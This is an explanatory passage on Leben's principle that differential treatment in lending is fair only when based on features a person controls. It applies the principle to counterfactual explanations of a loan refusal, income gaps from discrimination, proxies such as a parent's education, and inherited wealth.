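### Counting only what a person controls

Leben starts from the moral principle that treating two people differently is justified only by features plausibly under their control. Two kinds of counterfactual explanation can serve as evidence that a refusal was fair. Positive evidence is that a change the person could have made would have led to approval. This evidence is stronger when the change is easier, so "if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is better evidence than "if you had paid off $5,000 and changed careers". Negative evidence is that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as race, would not have led to approval.

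The principle supports Ana's complaint, even though her refusal appears to pass on both counts. Paying off €2,000 would have got her the loan, and changing the entry for sex would have made no difference. But she doesn't control the €200 a month that separates her from Ben, and the two explanations don't show this because they treat her income as a single attribute. To apply the principle properly, a checker would have to separate the part of her income that reflects her own choices from the part that doesn't, which again requires estimating how much discrimination cost her.

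The principle could therefore address pay that discrimination has lowered. It could also address proxies such as a parent's education or relatives' credit scores, which Leben considers unfair in lending even if they predict repayment. It doesn't correct inaccurate scores or biased labels. For example, a late payment is within a person's control, but the principle can't show whether a clerk recorded it fairly.

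It may also exclude too much. Someone who loses a job when a factory closes has no control over the drop in income, but a lender still needs to know whether that person can afford the repayments. Leben mentions an alternative standard based on whether a feature is relevant to the task. Income is clearly relevant, and so is the €200 that Ana never receives.

Leben acknowledges a conflict with repairing historical injustice. In 2019, the median Black family in the US had about $24,000 in wealth, compared with $188,000 for the median White family. If lenders consider wealth, they will probably approve White applicants more often. Leben argues that forcing equal approval rates would treat some individuals unfairly, and leaves open which kind of fairness should take priority. Inherited wealth makes the problem harder because people don't control whether they inherit it.
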